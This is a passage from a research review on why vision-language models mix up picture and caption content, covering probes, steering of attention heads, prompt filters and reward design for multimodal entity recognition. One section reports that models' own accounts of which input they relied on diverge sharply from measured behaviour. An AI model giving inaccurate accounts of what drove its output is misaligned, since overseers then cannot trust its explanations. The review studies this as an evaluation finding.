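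The photos and captions came from Flickr30k and MSCOCO, two standard collections in which people wrote five captions for each photo. To avoid pairing a photo with a caption that happened to fit it, the researchers used a program to score how similar in meaning each new caption was to the photo's own captions, and accepted it only if every score was below 0.2. A person checked 20 pairs in this range and found none in which the caption fitted the photo. The researchers also varied whether the photo or the caption came first, except for InstructBLIP, which always takes the image first.

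GPT-5.4-mini served as the judge. It read each answer, the photo's original captions and the mismatched caption, and decided whether the answer was mainly based on the image, the caption or neither. Answers based on one of the two sources count as valid. Selectivity is then:

selectivity = (valid answers from the requested source − valid answers from the other source) / all valid answers

Selectivity equals 1 if every valid answer uses the requested source, 0 if the valid answers use both sources equally often, and −1 if they all use the wrong source. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about captions, and its answer matches the caption 80 times, the image 15 times, and neither 5 times. The 5 answers that match neither are not valid, so selectivity is (80 − 15) / 95 ≈ 0.68.

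The judge agreed with human evaluators on 88 of 100 answers. Most disagreements were over brief or vague answers, which the judge assigned to one source and the evaluators assigned to neither. The judge disagreed on only one of the 87 answers that the evaluators assigned to a source.

### Results for 11 models

Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B had selectivity close to 1. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and every model except InstructBLIP-7B scored above 0.

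Models with image markers also did better than those without. These markers are special tokens that the software inserts before and after the image tokens. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3 have them, while LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision do not. The models without markers are also older, so this comparison alone cannot show that the markers made the difference.

InstructBLIP-7B's selectivity was below 0, meaning that it reported the wrong source more often than the right one. Hua and colleagues suspect that its fixed input order created a constant bias. That explanation seems incomplete. A model that always described the image would answer every image question correctly and every caption question incorrectly, so its selectivity would be 0 unless it also gave fewer valid answers to one kind of question.

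### Whether the model has the information

A model that answers wrongly may have mixed the two sources together internally, or it may have kept them apart and then used the wrong one. The same three researchers had examined these two possibilities a year earlier in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025). They tested four models of 7 billion parameters on simpler conflicts, such as a photo of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat".

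Like Venhoff and colleagues, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each layer's vectors. One type predicted what the image showed, and another predicted what the caption named. On Pascal VOC, one of their datasets, both were very accurate after the early layers, whichever source the question asked about. A third type predicted whether the image and caption matched, and its accuracy approached 100% in the final layers.

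The models nevertheless often gave the wrong answer. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the two sources disagreed:

| Dataset | Asked about the image | Asked about the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 91.7 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet100 | 88.3 | 86.6 |
| CUB-Color (colours of birds) | 59.4 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.4 | 98.4 |

Most of the wrong answers came from the source the question didn't ask about. On the two CIFAR datasets, whose photos are tiny, the model relied heavily on the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision instead lost far more accuracy on questions about captions than on questions about images. This is consistent with visual bias, but the Qwen results show that the bias is not a general tendency of multimodal models.

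A probe can find information that the model does not use. Hua and colleagues therefore also clustered the model's internal vectors and checked whether the clusters matched what the images showed or what the captions named. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on CIFAR-100, the clusters matched the captions even when the question was about the image. On Pascal VOC, they matched whichever source the question asked about. Across models, datasets and questions, the correlation between this measure and accuracy was 0.94. But the correlation used vectors from the last layer, which directly determine the answer, so it is weak evidence of what led to the choice.

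### Markers and content as cues

A model can tell the image from the text using either the markers or differences between the vectors themselves. Hua and colleagues (2026) tested how much each contributes in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3-14B.

They first replaced the usual markers with arbitrary labels, putting "Dax:" before the image and "Wug:" before the caption, and asked the models for the content of Dax or Wug. Qwen and Gemma were almost perfect and InternVL3 was well above chance, so these models can retrieve content by its label alone.

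Image and text vectors also differ clearly before the language model's first layer processes them. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Vectors from the same source had an average similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.02 for an image vector and a text vector. A linear probe classified vectors as image or text with 99.9% accuracy.

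The main test removed the markers or swapped them, so that "Caption:" came before the image and the image marker came before the caption. The table compares the result with what would happen if the models used only one of the two cues:

| Change | Using only markers | Using only content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers removed | Selectivity near 0 | No effect | Lower, but well above 0 |
| Markers swapped | Selectivity below 0 | No effect | Lower, but well above 0 |

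The models therefore used both cues, and relied more on content when the two conflicted.

These averages combine two questions with very different results. When the researchers removed or swapped the markers, the models still reported image content accurately, but their accuracy on caption content fell to about chance, and below chance for InternVL3. The models then described the image about half the time when asked for the caption.

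Part of this may be a reasonable response to an unclear question. If nothing in the prompt is labelled "Caption", a model could take "What is in the caption?" as a request to describe the picture, since captions describe pictures. Hua and colleagues tested the wording by calling the text a "caption", a "text" or a "document" in both its label and the question. With all labels intact, selectivity was high for all three words. Without them, it fell sharply for "caption" and "document" but hardly changed for "text", except in InternVL3, where "text" was also somewhat affected.

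Any written words are text, but a short sentence is a caption or a document only if something identifies it as one. Hua and colleagues add that documents can contain images, so the word "document" is less clearly tied to one type of input.

Ma and colleagues ask for the entities "in the given text", the wording that depends least on markers. But a model can still confuse that text with writing in the picture, such as the name on a player's shirt. In one of Hua and colleagues' examples, the caption was about a woman cooking. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B what the caption said, it answered "pain is temporary, quitting lasts forever", which was written on a building in the photo.

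### How markers affect the words after them

The effect of a marker could remain in the marker's own vectors, or it could spread to the vectors of the words and image patches that it labels. Hua and colleagues separated these possibilities by restoring activations, which are the internal vectors that a model computes for its input:

1. They ran the model on a normal prompt and saved the activations for the image and the caption, but not those for the markers.
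2. They ran it again without markers.
3. In this second run, they replaced the activations for the image and the caption with the saved ones and let the model answer.

The saved activations raised selectivity for caption questions from near 0 to about 0.6 in Gemma and Qwen, with a smaller improvement in InternVL3. At 0.6, a model reports the caption in 80% of its valid answers and the image in 20%. So the word "Caption:" changes how the model represents the words that follow it, and that change helps the model identify them later. Since the recovery was only partial, the markers probably also have a more direct effect.

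In another experiment, Hua and colleagues tried to make the models confuse the two sources. They kept the model's parameters fixed and trained two vectors, one to add to the image and one to add to the caption. They optimised the vectors on 4,000 MSCOCO examples so that a question about the image would produce the caption's content, and vice versa. In separate runs, they added the vectors to either the markers or the content, and at different layers.

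On 100 new examples, adding vectors to the markers in Qwen2.5-VL-32B brought selectivity close to −1 across a wide range of early and middle layers, meaning the model almost always reported the wrong source. Adding vectors to the content also brought selectivity below 0, but less reliably. Both had little effect in the later layers. The pattern was similar in InternVL3-14B, but in Gemma-3-12B the vectors stopped working by the middle layers.

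This suggests that the models settle fairly early which content belongs to which source, and that later changes can't reverse it. The experiment is weaker evidence about how ordinary mistakes arise, because optimised vectors can force behaviour that never occurs in normal use. The answers also became garbled, as in "A of food on table". Adding a trained vector to the first or last token of the prompt also caused many wrong attributions in Qwen and InternVL3, though usually fewer than adding one to the markers.

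### What models say about the input they used

Asking a model whether a name in its answer came from the picture would be a convenient check if its reply were reliable. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested how well such replies match what models do. It covered eight open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families and two proprietary ones, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

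In one task, a model gets a film's plot summary and poster and lists the film's genres. It also states which genres it would have listed from the summary alone and from the poster alone. The researchers then run the model on each input alone. If one of these runs gives the same genres as the run with both, that input was enough by itself; otherwise, the answer needed both.

| What the answer needed | According to the model | Measured |
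|---|---|---|
| Text | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Image | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Both | 14.3% | 38.0% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |

The models reported needing both inputs in 14.3% of cases, but the measured share was 38.0%. They also reported relying on the text alone almost twice as often as the tests showed. If the same happens in GMNER, a model that added a club because of the picture might well report that it relied on the sentence.

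The measured figures are sensitive to small changes, however, because one added or missing genre counted as a different answer. Asking the open-weight models for the self-report changed their genres for a median of 59.8% of the inputs, so some answers that appear to need both inputs may just be unstable. When Javadov and colleagues used the same prompt on both sides of the comparison, the gap for these models grew, to 14.8% stated and 54.1% measured. The difference between prompts therefore can't explain the gap, but the models' sensitivity to any change in their input still could.

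The models also underestimated how often an input they had not seen would change their answers. Given only the summary or only the poster, they predicted that the other input would change the genres they listed in a median of 9.6% of cases, but adding it changed them in 70.1%. Asking a model what it would have listed without the picture is therefore a poor substitute for removing the picture.

Self-reports did better on a set of 55 questions about driving scenes. The researchers divided each scene's six camera views into two groups of three, and annotators had marked the view that contained the answer. When an attribution pointed to a single group, the models' self-reports were correct 97.3% of the time. Inferring the group from which run reproduced the answer was correct 86.9% of the time.

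A model may thus be fairly good at saying where evidence is, but worse at saying whether its answer depended on that evidence. In GMNER, for example, a model's answer to "Is Manchester United mentioned in the sentence?" is probably more reliable than its answer to "Did you list Manchester United because of the picture?", since the second question is about what caused its output.

### From one question to a list of names

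A model can have near-perfect selectivity and still include image-only entities in a list. Hua and colleagues' judge labels each answer with the one source it is mainly based on. If it were given the answer "Louis Van Gaal, Premier League, Manchester United", it would probably label the whole list as coming from the text. Selectivity for this answer would then be 1, although one of the three names is wrong.

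Some answers that mix the image and the text are excluded from the selectivity calculation. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B correctly described a photo of a woman in blue mopping a street but added a tourist information building from the mismatched caption. The judge labelled this answer as based on neither source, so it was not counted. Such answers must have been rare, since almost all of the model's answers were valid, but they are the closest parallel to an entity list that includes one name from the picture.

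One could instead calculate selectivity name by name. If every name that is absent from the sentence came from the picture, the result would be:

selectivity = 1 − 2 × N-Rate

For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, this gives 1 − 2 × 0.292 ≈ 0.42 with direct prompting and 0.88 with reasoning and three examples. The 0.42 is far below the near-perfect score of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-32B on whole captions, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The real value is also probably higher than 0.42, because some absent names will have come from elsewhere.

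A model has more chances to make a mistake when it lists names than when it copies a caption. A caption is one piece of text, and once the model has begun to copy it, the next words follow easily. In a list, each name is a separate choice. If the model had an independent 5% chance of adding a name from the picture at each of three points, about 14% of its lists would contain at least one such name (1 − 0.95³).

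The picture and the sentence in a real post are also often about the same thing, whereas Hua and colleagues deliberately chose unrelated pairs, such as a photo with a horse and a caption that mentions a kitchen. Manchester United fits well with a sentence about Van Gaal, which could make it harder for a model to keep the sources apart, as overlapping sources do for people. Some entities also appear in both sources, and selectivity has no category for them. In the Spurs post, the club is on the cake box and in the sentence, so the model must not exclude a name just because the picture shows it.

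No study appears to have applied these tests to GMNER, though it would not be hard to do. Researchers could include "Text:" before the sentence in some prompts and omit it in others, vary whether the prompt calls the sentence a "text", a "caption" or a "tweet", and compare N-Count across these prompts.

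## How an instruction to use only the text is followed or overridden

A GMNER prompt includes a picture but tells the model to take the names from the text. The distinction between modality preference and modality following helps explain why a model sometimes fails to do so. Modality preference is which input the model relies on more when the instruction specifies neither, while modality following is whether it relies on the input that the instruction specifies. A model may prefer pictures and still use the text whenever instructed to, so a preference for pictures does not by itself explain image-only entities. Hua and colleagues' selectivity measures modality following, since their questions always specify a source.

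### Which input wins by default

*Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models favour the image or the text, using a benchmark called MC². Each of its 2,000 samples combines a photo, a question, and a short text that supports a different answer from the photo. In one sample, the photo shows a cake shaped like a fire truck, while the text describes one that looks like a police car. The eight tasks include recognising objects, sports and colours, counting, and judging emotions.

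Language models wrote the texts, and three people checked that each input led to its own answer. The tested models chose between the two answers twice, with the options in opposite orders, and the researchers discarded choices that changed with the order. Given only one of the inputs, every model answered more than 95% of the questions correctly on average, so misreading can explain few of the results. The measure of preference is:

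vision ratio = answers from the picture / (answers from the picture + answers from the text)

| Model | From the picture | From the text | Vision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.9% | 77.2% | 13.4% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.6% | 56.5% | 36.6% |
| InternVL3-9B | 34.0% | 48.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.2% | 35.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.4% | 20.0% | 78.6% |
| InternVL3-78B | 69.5% | 15.8% | 81.5% |

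Most models favoured the text, except Qwen2.5-VL, the larger InternVL3 models and GPT-4o-mini. Within each family, larger models leaned more towards the picture. The preference also varied greatly by task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the picture in 77.6% of questions about objects but 18.0% of those about emotions. Naming an entity is more like recognising an object than an emotion, so this model may favour the picture more strongly for names than it does on average.

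Ma and colleagues also measured N-Rate for the Qwen2.5-VL family. So far, the family's preference for pictures has been found alongside its image-only entities but not shown to cause them. The 72-billion-parameter model has the stronger preference for pictures, yet its published N-Rate with reasoning and examples is lower than the smaller model's. With direct prompting, GLM-4.5V had almost as high an N-Rate as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, although GLM-4V-9B, an older and smaller relative, leaned towards the text.

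A model's preference can also change with the test. *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the MC² samples but let the models answer in their own words. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then gave the text's answer in 55.3% of cases and the picture's in 32.7%, the opposite of the earlier result. When asked to think step by step, it favoured the picture again, by 49.3% to 34.4%. But Ma and colleagues' prompts with reasoning led to fewer absent names, so a shift towards the picture in one task does not predict more image-only entities in another.

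### Telling the model to use the text

GMNER instructions name the text, so following matters more here than preference. Pan and colleagues added the sentence "Answer the question based on the text" to the MC² prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each input:

| Model | Picture, no source named | Text, no source named | Picture, told to use the text | Text, told to use the text |
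|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3 | 42.2 | 24.9 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7 | 55.3 | 20.2 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5 | 54.6 | 30.7 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.1 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 68.4 |

The instruction helped all four models, but they still gave the picture's answer in 18% to 31% of cases.

In the original MC² study, such an instruction was less reliable. It raised InternVL3-14B's share of text answers from 37.5% to 52.8%, but lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's from 78.3% to 68.9%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop. One of their prompts tells the model to prioritise the text "in case of inconsistency", which may encourage it to compare the inputs and so pay more attention to the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share rose only from 35.4% to 37.7%, but the detailed tables give identical results for this model whether it was told to use the text or the picture, which is probably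 a copying error.

Ignoring a picture does not seem harder for models than ignoring text. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) gave models a picture or a sentence that contradicted their prior knowledge, and told them either to use that evidence or to answer from what they already knew. When told to answer from prior knowledge, they ignored the picture in 68.9% of cases and the sentence in 69.5%. When told to use the evidence, they followed the sentence in 73.9% of cases but the picture in only 45.7%. In GMNER, the model has to ignore the picture and rely on a sentence rather than prior knowledge, so the rate at which models failed to ignore the picture here, almost a third, may not apply.

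### Where the model settles on an input

In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model between the instruction and the answer. They built 2,000 samples from MC² and added instructions such as "You should follow the textual context rather than the visual content". Most of their results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

The tokens of the answer could get information directly from the picture and the text, or indirectly from the tokens of the instruction. To find out which route matters, the researchers used attention knockout. They prevented one group of tokens from drawing on another in three neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how the probabilities of the two rival answers changed:

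effect = ± D(P ‖ Q)

P and Q are the probabilities of the rival answers before and after the block, each rescaled to add up to 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The sign is negative if the block makes the named input's answer less likely. For example, if a block lowers that answer's probability from 80% to 50%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19, and the effect is −0.19.

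| Blocked route | Result |
|---|---|
| From the named input to the instruction | Large shift away from the named input's answer |
| From the named input to the answer | Hardly any change |
| From the picture to the text, when the instruction names the picture | Much smaller shift than from the picture to the instruction |

The models therefore relied mainly on the indirect route. The words that named the source mattered, rather than the instruction's position just before the answer. Another part of the prompt, which asked for a single-word answer, was just as close, but blocking the route to it had little effect. The result was the same when the researchers swapped the two parts.

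Next, they converted the vectors of intermediate layers into scores for possible next words to see what the instruction tokens contained at each layer. Shu and colleagues used the same method in their study of misread signs. They then checked which of the two answers got the highest score at any instruction token. When the model followed the instruction, the named input's answer was ahead only about half the time in the early layers, no better than chance. In the deep layers, it was ahead in over 95% of cases, matching the model's final answer.

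When the model failed to follow the instruction, the other input's answer overtook the named input's answer in the deep layers, so this figure can't be explained by the instruction tokens always favouring the named input. The choice at the instruction tokens also matched the choice at the answer tokens in over 90% of cases, whether or not the model followed the instruction.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the process has three stages:

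1. In the shallow layers, attention gathers information from both inputs at the instruction tokens and strengthens both answers about equally.
2. In the deep layers, attention strengthens the named input's answer more than its rival.
3. The answer tokens take over the result from the instruction tokens.

Attention shifted the scores towards the named input even in the failed samples, so the instruction had some effect there, but not enough. The MLPs, the other part of each layer, had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that MLPs mainly store knowledge from training and can work against information in the prompt. This may explain some failures, but they did not test it by changing the MLPs.

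### The attention heads involved

Each attention layer has many heads, which calculate their attention weights separately. Zhang and colleagues scored each head by how far its output moved the instruction tokens towards the answer from the input named in the instruction. Only a few heads in the deep layers had a strong effect. Just five heads were in both the top 40 for instructions to use the text and the top 40 for instructions to use the picture.

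They then changed these heads' outputs at the instruction tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

- **Blocking.** They took samples in which the model had followed the instruction and set the outputs of the top 40 heads, about 5% of the total, to zero. Text following fell by about 60 percentage points from 100%.
- **Amplifying.** They took samples in which the model had failed and multiplied the outputs of the top 30 heads. The model now followed the instruction in up to about 60% of them.

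The researchers chose samples whose score could only fall in the blocking test and only rise in the amplifying test, so the results need to be compared with those for random heads. Blocking random heads had minimal effect, and amplifying them helped less than amplifying the targeted heads.

The heads also seem fairly specific to this ability. Blocking 30 of them lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 68.3 to 66.9, and its score on a test of following instructions about text from 66.4 to 65.3. Amplification has a limit, since multiplying the heads' outputs by 18 reduced modality following to nearly zero.

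### Steering towards the text

Steering means changing a model's internal calculations as it runs, without retraining it. In the MC² study, Zhang and colleagues asked the same questions twice, once with an instruction to use the text and once with an instruction to use the picture. They averaged the difference between the model's internal vectors at the last token of the prompt, scaled it, and added it to the vectors of all tokens at one layer. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of text answers from 35.4% to 63.6%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt worked almost as well, at 61.1%.

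Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested this kind of steering with the inputs in different orders. They gave models two passages with different false answers to the same question, one as text and the other as a picture of the written passage. Their measure of the preference is:

gap = 100 × (picture followed − text followed) / (picture followed + text followed)

The gap is +100 if the model follows only the picture and −100 if it follows only the text. For 8 of 13 models on one dataset and 6 of 13 on another, the preferred input changed when the order changed. The table shows what happened when they steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards the text:

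| Steering strength | Gap, picture first | Gap, text first |
|---|---|---|
| None | −38.6 | +77.8 |
| 1 | −45.1 | +80.6 |
| 3 | −70.2 | +65.0 |
| 5 | −87.0 | +60.0 |

When the text came first, strong steering reduced the model's preference for the picture. When the picture came first, the model already preferred the text, and steering made that preference much stronger. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because they wanted models to treat the two inputs evenly. For the names in GMNER, however, the model should always follow the text, so a stronger preference for it would be welcome. The bigger problem for GMNER is in the text-first column, where the gap was +60 even with the strongest steering, meaning the model followed the picture four times as often as the text.

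These pictures showed written passages, so the exact figures may not hold for photos. But whether the sentence or the picture comes first in a GMNER prompt could well affect how often the model follows the picture.

Pan and colleagues steered individual attention heads instead. They ran each conflict sample three times: with both inputs, with only the picture, and with only the text. Then they copied one head's output from a single-input run into the run with both inputs and measured the change in this margin:

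margin = log P(picture's answer) − log P(text's answer)

A useful head should raise the margin when its output comes from the picture-only run and lower it when its output comes from the text-only run. The head's score is the smaller of these two effects, averaged over the samples, so a head that has only one of the effects scores low. Ten samples were enough to choose 30 heads per model.

To steer the model towards the text, they added up to 30 to these heads' attention scores for text tokens and subtracted the same amount for picture tokens. Because attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, the full shift of 30 at the top head multiplies the weight of a text token relative to a picture token by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. That head practically stops attending to the picture, although most other heads still can.

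When the chosen heads were steered, the four models gave the text's answer in 80.6% to 86.8% of MC² cases and the picture's answer in 1.3% to 4.7%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, steering the chosen heads produced 86.8% text answers, while steering random heads produced 44.6% and steering random heads from the same layers produced 50.6%. Steering all heads was no better than steering the chosen 30.

Steering the same heads also worked on three other benchmarks. One of them, CorrelationQA, pairs text with related but misleading pictures, such as a description of a giraffe with a picture of a zebra. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use the text did not reduce the share of answers taken from the picture, which went from 21.7% to 22.7%. Steering lowered that share to 7.7% but raised the share of answers taken from the text only from 46.7% to 52.6%, so preventing a wrong answer from the picture did not always lead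 to the right one.

### From rival answers to extra names

In the MC² experiments, each question has two rival answers. For example, the cake is shaped like either a fire truck or a police car, and choosing one means rejecting the other. An entity that appears only in the image has no such rival. Nothing in the Van Gaal sentence contradicts Manchester United, so a model can correctly list both names in the sentence and then add the club.

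Ma and colleagues' results suggest that most absent names are additions of this kind. Written reasoning removed hundreds of absent names from Qwen2.5-VL-72B's lists but added hardly any correct ones. If the absent names had been replacing correct names, many correct names should have returned.

The difference affects how one would measure the model's choice. Pan and colleagues' margin compares the picture's answer with the text's answer. For a list, the relevant comparison comes after the last correct name, when the model can either continue or stop:

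margin = log P(Manchester United) − log P(end of the list)

Steering may also work better when the text offers an alternative to what the image shows. In MC², more attention to the text makes "police car" more likely, which leaves less probability for "fire truck". More attention to the Van Gaal sentence makes its own names more likely, but once the model has listed them, it must still stop because the text contains no more names. Less attention to the picture might help more, because the extra name comes from there.

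The indirect route through the instruction tokens is the part of the account most likely to carry over. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on a task with longer answers, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B captioned photos accompanied by misleading text. Blocking the route from the picture to the instruction lowered METEOR, a measure of similarity to human captions, from 20.0 to 2.3. Blocking the direct route from the picture to the answer left it at 20.0. The score of 2.3 suggests that the captions had become almost useless, so the result supports the indirect route but does not show how the model's answer comes to follow one input over the other.

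The route also depends on the order of the parts of the prompt. In these models, a token can use information only from earlier tokens. If a GMNER prompt puts the instruction before the sentence, the instruction tokens cannot take in information from the sentence, so the model has to apply the instruction in some other way.

The idea that the model settles the contents of a whole list at the instruction tokens is conjecture. A one-word answer needs only one choice, but a list needs a decision about each name, and the instruction tokens don't change once the model starts writing. The tokens might pass on a general preference for the text or a set of suitable names, or the model might compare each name with the sentence as it writes. The experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities.

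It is also not known whether the same attention heads matter in GMNER. Steering the heads that Pan and colleagues identified worked on several benchmarks, but those benchmarks also had rival answers. One could test this by steering the same heads during GMNER and comparing the N-Count with that from steering random heads.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test closer to the problem of extra names, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B translated sentences that came with pictures. They write that steering the model towards the text keeps objects from the picture out of the translation. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, steering scored 10.2 from English to Turkish and 19.89 from Turkish to English, compared with 9.45 and 18.98 for an instruction alone. These gains are small, and BLEU does not count added objects, so it is unclear whether fewer additions caused them.

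In GMNER, the model must take the names from the sentence but find the boxes in the picture. It sometimes needs the picture for the type too, as with Loki the dog. Steering the whole answer towards the text could reduce the number of names that are not in the sentence but make the boxes worse. If the model writes its answer as triples, the steering would have to be on for each name and off for the type and box that follow.

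## What lowers the count: prompts, training and a text check

A text check takes much less work than steering and needs only the model's output. A program looks up each reported name in the sentence and deletes any that don't appear there. N-Count and N-Rate then fall to zero by definition, as long as the filter and the measure use the same matching rule.

### Deleting absent names

For Qwen2.5-VL-72B with direct prompting, the published figures show what the filter would do to the other scores, assuming that they all describe the same outputs. Every deleted name was wrong, so recall stays at 59.8% and only the number of reported names shrinks:

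filtered precision = precision / (1 − N-Rate) = 32.2% / (1 − 0.292) ≈ 45.5%

F1 rises from 41.9 to about 51.7. The same calculation for the other prompts gives:

| Model | Method | F1 | F1 with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Direct prompting | 41.9 | 51.7 |
| | Chain of thought | 48.4 | 53.4 |
| | Chain of thought and three examples | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| GLM-4.5V | Direct prompting | 49.4 | 58.4 |
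| | Chain of thought | 59.3 | 68.4 |
| | Chain of thought and three examples | 59.7 | 64.8 |

For Qwen, direct prompting with the filter scores better than chain-of-thought prompting without it, although the filter does no reasoning. A low N-Rate alone is therefore not evidence that a model reasons better about its two inputs. For GLM-4.5V, the filter also changes which prompt is best. The examples removed many absent names but came with more errors of other kinds, and the filter removes absent names even without examples.

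The filter doesn't catch wrong types or ordinary words such as "squad". It would also remove "Tottenham Hotspur" in the Spurs post, although the model had found the right club. A better filter would first look for an alias or a close match in the sentence and replace the model's answer with the sentence's wording, which could also raise recall.

### Keeping other names out of the output

A stricter approach prevents the model from writing a name that isn't in the text. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026), a language model copies out its input and puts tags around the phrases it selects. At each step, a program allows only tokens that continue the input or belong to a valid tag. After "Louis Van Gaal forgets", the model could write "who" or open a tag, but not write "Manchester".

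They tested six models on six text-only datasets, two of them for named entities. Every tagged phrase appeared in the input. They also asked some of the models for an ordinary list of phrases, each with a few words of context copied from the input to locate it. For 8.5% of those phrases, the context did not appear in the input.

The guarantee from constrained tagging did not make the models better at choosing phrases. On English news, Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning scored an F1 of 72.8 with constrained tagging and 84.1 when it listed the phrases instead. When tagging, a model copies the whole input and can open a tag at any phrase, and the models opened too many. On the same dataset, 12.8% of tagged phrases had the right type but the wrong boundaries, compared with 3.7% of listed phrases.

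Constrained tagging also needs access to the model's next-token scores, so unlike the deletion filter, it does not work through a chat interface that returns only text. Štulc and Drchal did not test constrained tagging with pictures. In the Van Gaal post, the constraint would block "Manchester United", but the model might then tag "his squad" as an organisation, an error that N-Count does not include.

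Another approach keeps the picture mostly out of the step that finds the names. In *MAKAR* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a tagger finds the names by reading the post together with background notes from a multimodal model. If the tagger's confidence in a name's boundaries or type is below 0.5, a multimodal model searches the web and corrects the entry. The correction is free text, so it could still introduce a name from the picture.

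Finding names without the picture reduces accuracy only slightly on Twitter-GMNER. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the text-only system BARTNER scored 79.8 on names and types, and a multimodal version scored 80.4. The text-only approach would still get the type wrong for posts like the one about Loki the dog.

### Instructions, reasoning steps and examples

One of the longer prompts from Ma and colleagues divides the work into four steps:

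1. Give priority to the text, count the entities in it and list them.
2. Choose a type for each one.
3. Decide whether each one is visible in the picture.
4. Give a box for each visible entity and None for the others.

The first step includes the ban on entities that appear only in the image. Another prompt tells the model not to "invent" such entities.

The order of the steps may help as much as the ban. The model lists the names before it describes anything in the picture, and the later steps only add information about those names. But the picture is in the context from the start, so it can still affect the first step.

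Solved examples demonstrate the same rule without stating it, and they also show the annotators' conventions, which a ban does not.

Ma and colleagues do not report N-Rate for the same prompt with and without the ban, so the ban's separate effect is unknown. If only the chain-of-thought prompts included the ban, that one sentence may have caused part of the improvement that came with written reasoning.

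The closest evidence comes from a training experiment by Ma and colleagues. When they removed the step-by-step checks and warnings from their training instructions, F1 fell from 82.8 to 80.9 on names and types, and from 70.6 to 66.7 on complete triples, which include the location. The checks and warnings thus seem to have helped more with locations than with names.

### The first stage of MCR

Modality-aware Consistency Reasoning (MCR) trains a model to carry out such steps by itself. It starts from four constraints, one for each part of the task:

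- **Entity recognition:** the names come from the text.
- **Type classification:** the text decides, and the picture helps if the text is not enough.
- **Visual entailment:** the model checks whether the picture shows the entity.
- **Visual grounding:** the model finds the entity's box in the picture.

In the first stage, templates and other models, including DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, produce written reasoning for the training data. The models receive the sentence, the picture, the constraints and the correct answer, and explain how to reach that answer. For the Spurs post, one explanation lists the two names in the sentence, labels both as organisations, and gives a box only for Spurs.

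Ma and colleagues produced 55,712 training samples in this way, in several styles. They used part of them for supervised fine-tuning, with this loss:

loss = −[log P(reasoning | post) + log P(answer | post, reasoning)]

The loss is low if the model gives a high probability to the written reasoning and to the correct answer that follows it. The explanations start from a known answer, so they teach a model what good reasoning looks like but don't record how any model found the answer.

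### The five rewards

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own reasoning and answers, and a program scores them against the gold labels. To do so, the program pairs reported names with gold names so that the total overlap in wording is as large as possible. Each name can belong to only one pair. There are five rewards:

| Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Count | How close the number of reported entities is to the number of gold ones |
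| Span | Overlap in wording, averaged over the pairs |
| Type | Share of pairs with the right type |
| Entailment | Share of pairs where the model is right about whether the picture shows the entity |
| Localisation | Overlap of the boxes, averaged over the pairs, with overlaps below a threshold set to zero |

The total reward is a weighted sum of the five. None of them checks whether a name is in the sentence. In the Van Gaal example, the program would pair the two correct names with the two gold names and leave Manchester United without a partner. The four rewards that depend on pairs would stay the same, and only the count reward would fall:

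count reward = 1 − (3 − 2) × 0.4 = 0.6

The penalty for each extra name is 0.4 if the gold answer has one or two entities, 0.2 if it has three or four, and 0.1 if it has more. Adding "squad" would incur the same penalty as adding Manchester United. The second stage therefore discourages all extra names, without singling out image-only entities.

Ma and colleagues added the count reward because the model had become too cautious after the first stage and left out entities to avoid visual bias. The other rewards do little to prevent this, since a missing name has no pair and doesn't lower their averages. With the count reward, reporting one name when there are two gives 1 − (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5, slightly worse than reporting three.

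The published scores suggest that the caution was mild. Judging by its recall and precision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported about 2,506 entities after the first stage of MCR and 2,552 after the second, compared with 2,543 gold entities. It reported about 2,491 after plain supervised fine-tuning, so the first stage did not make it more cautious than plain fine-tuning did.

### The group-relative update

To turn rewards into training, Ma and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes eight answers for each post, and the program compares each answer with the rest of its group:

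advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

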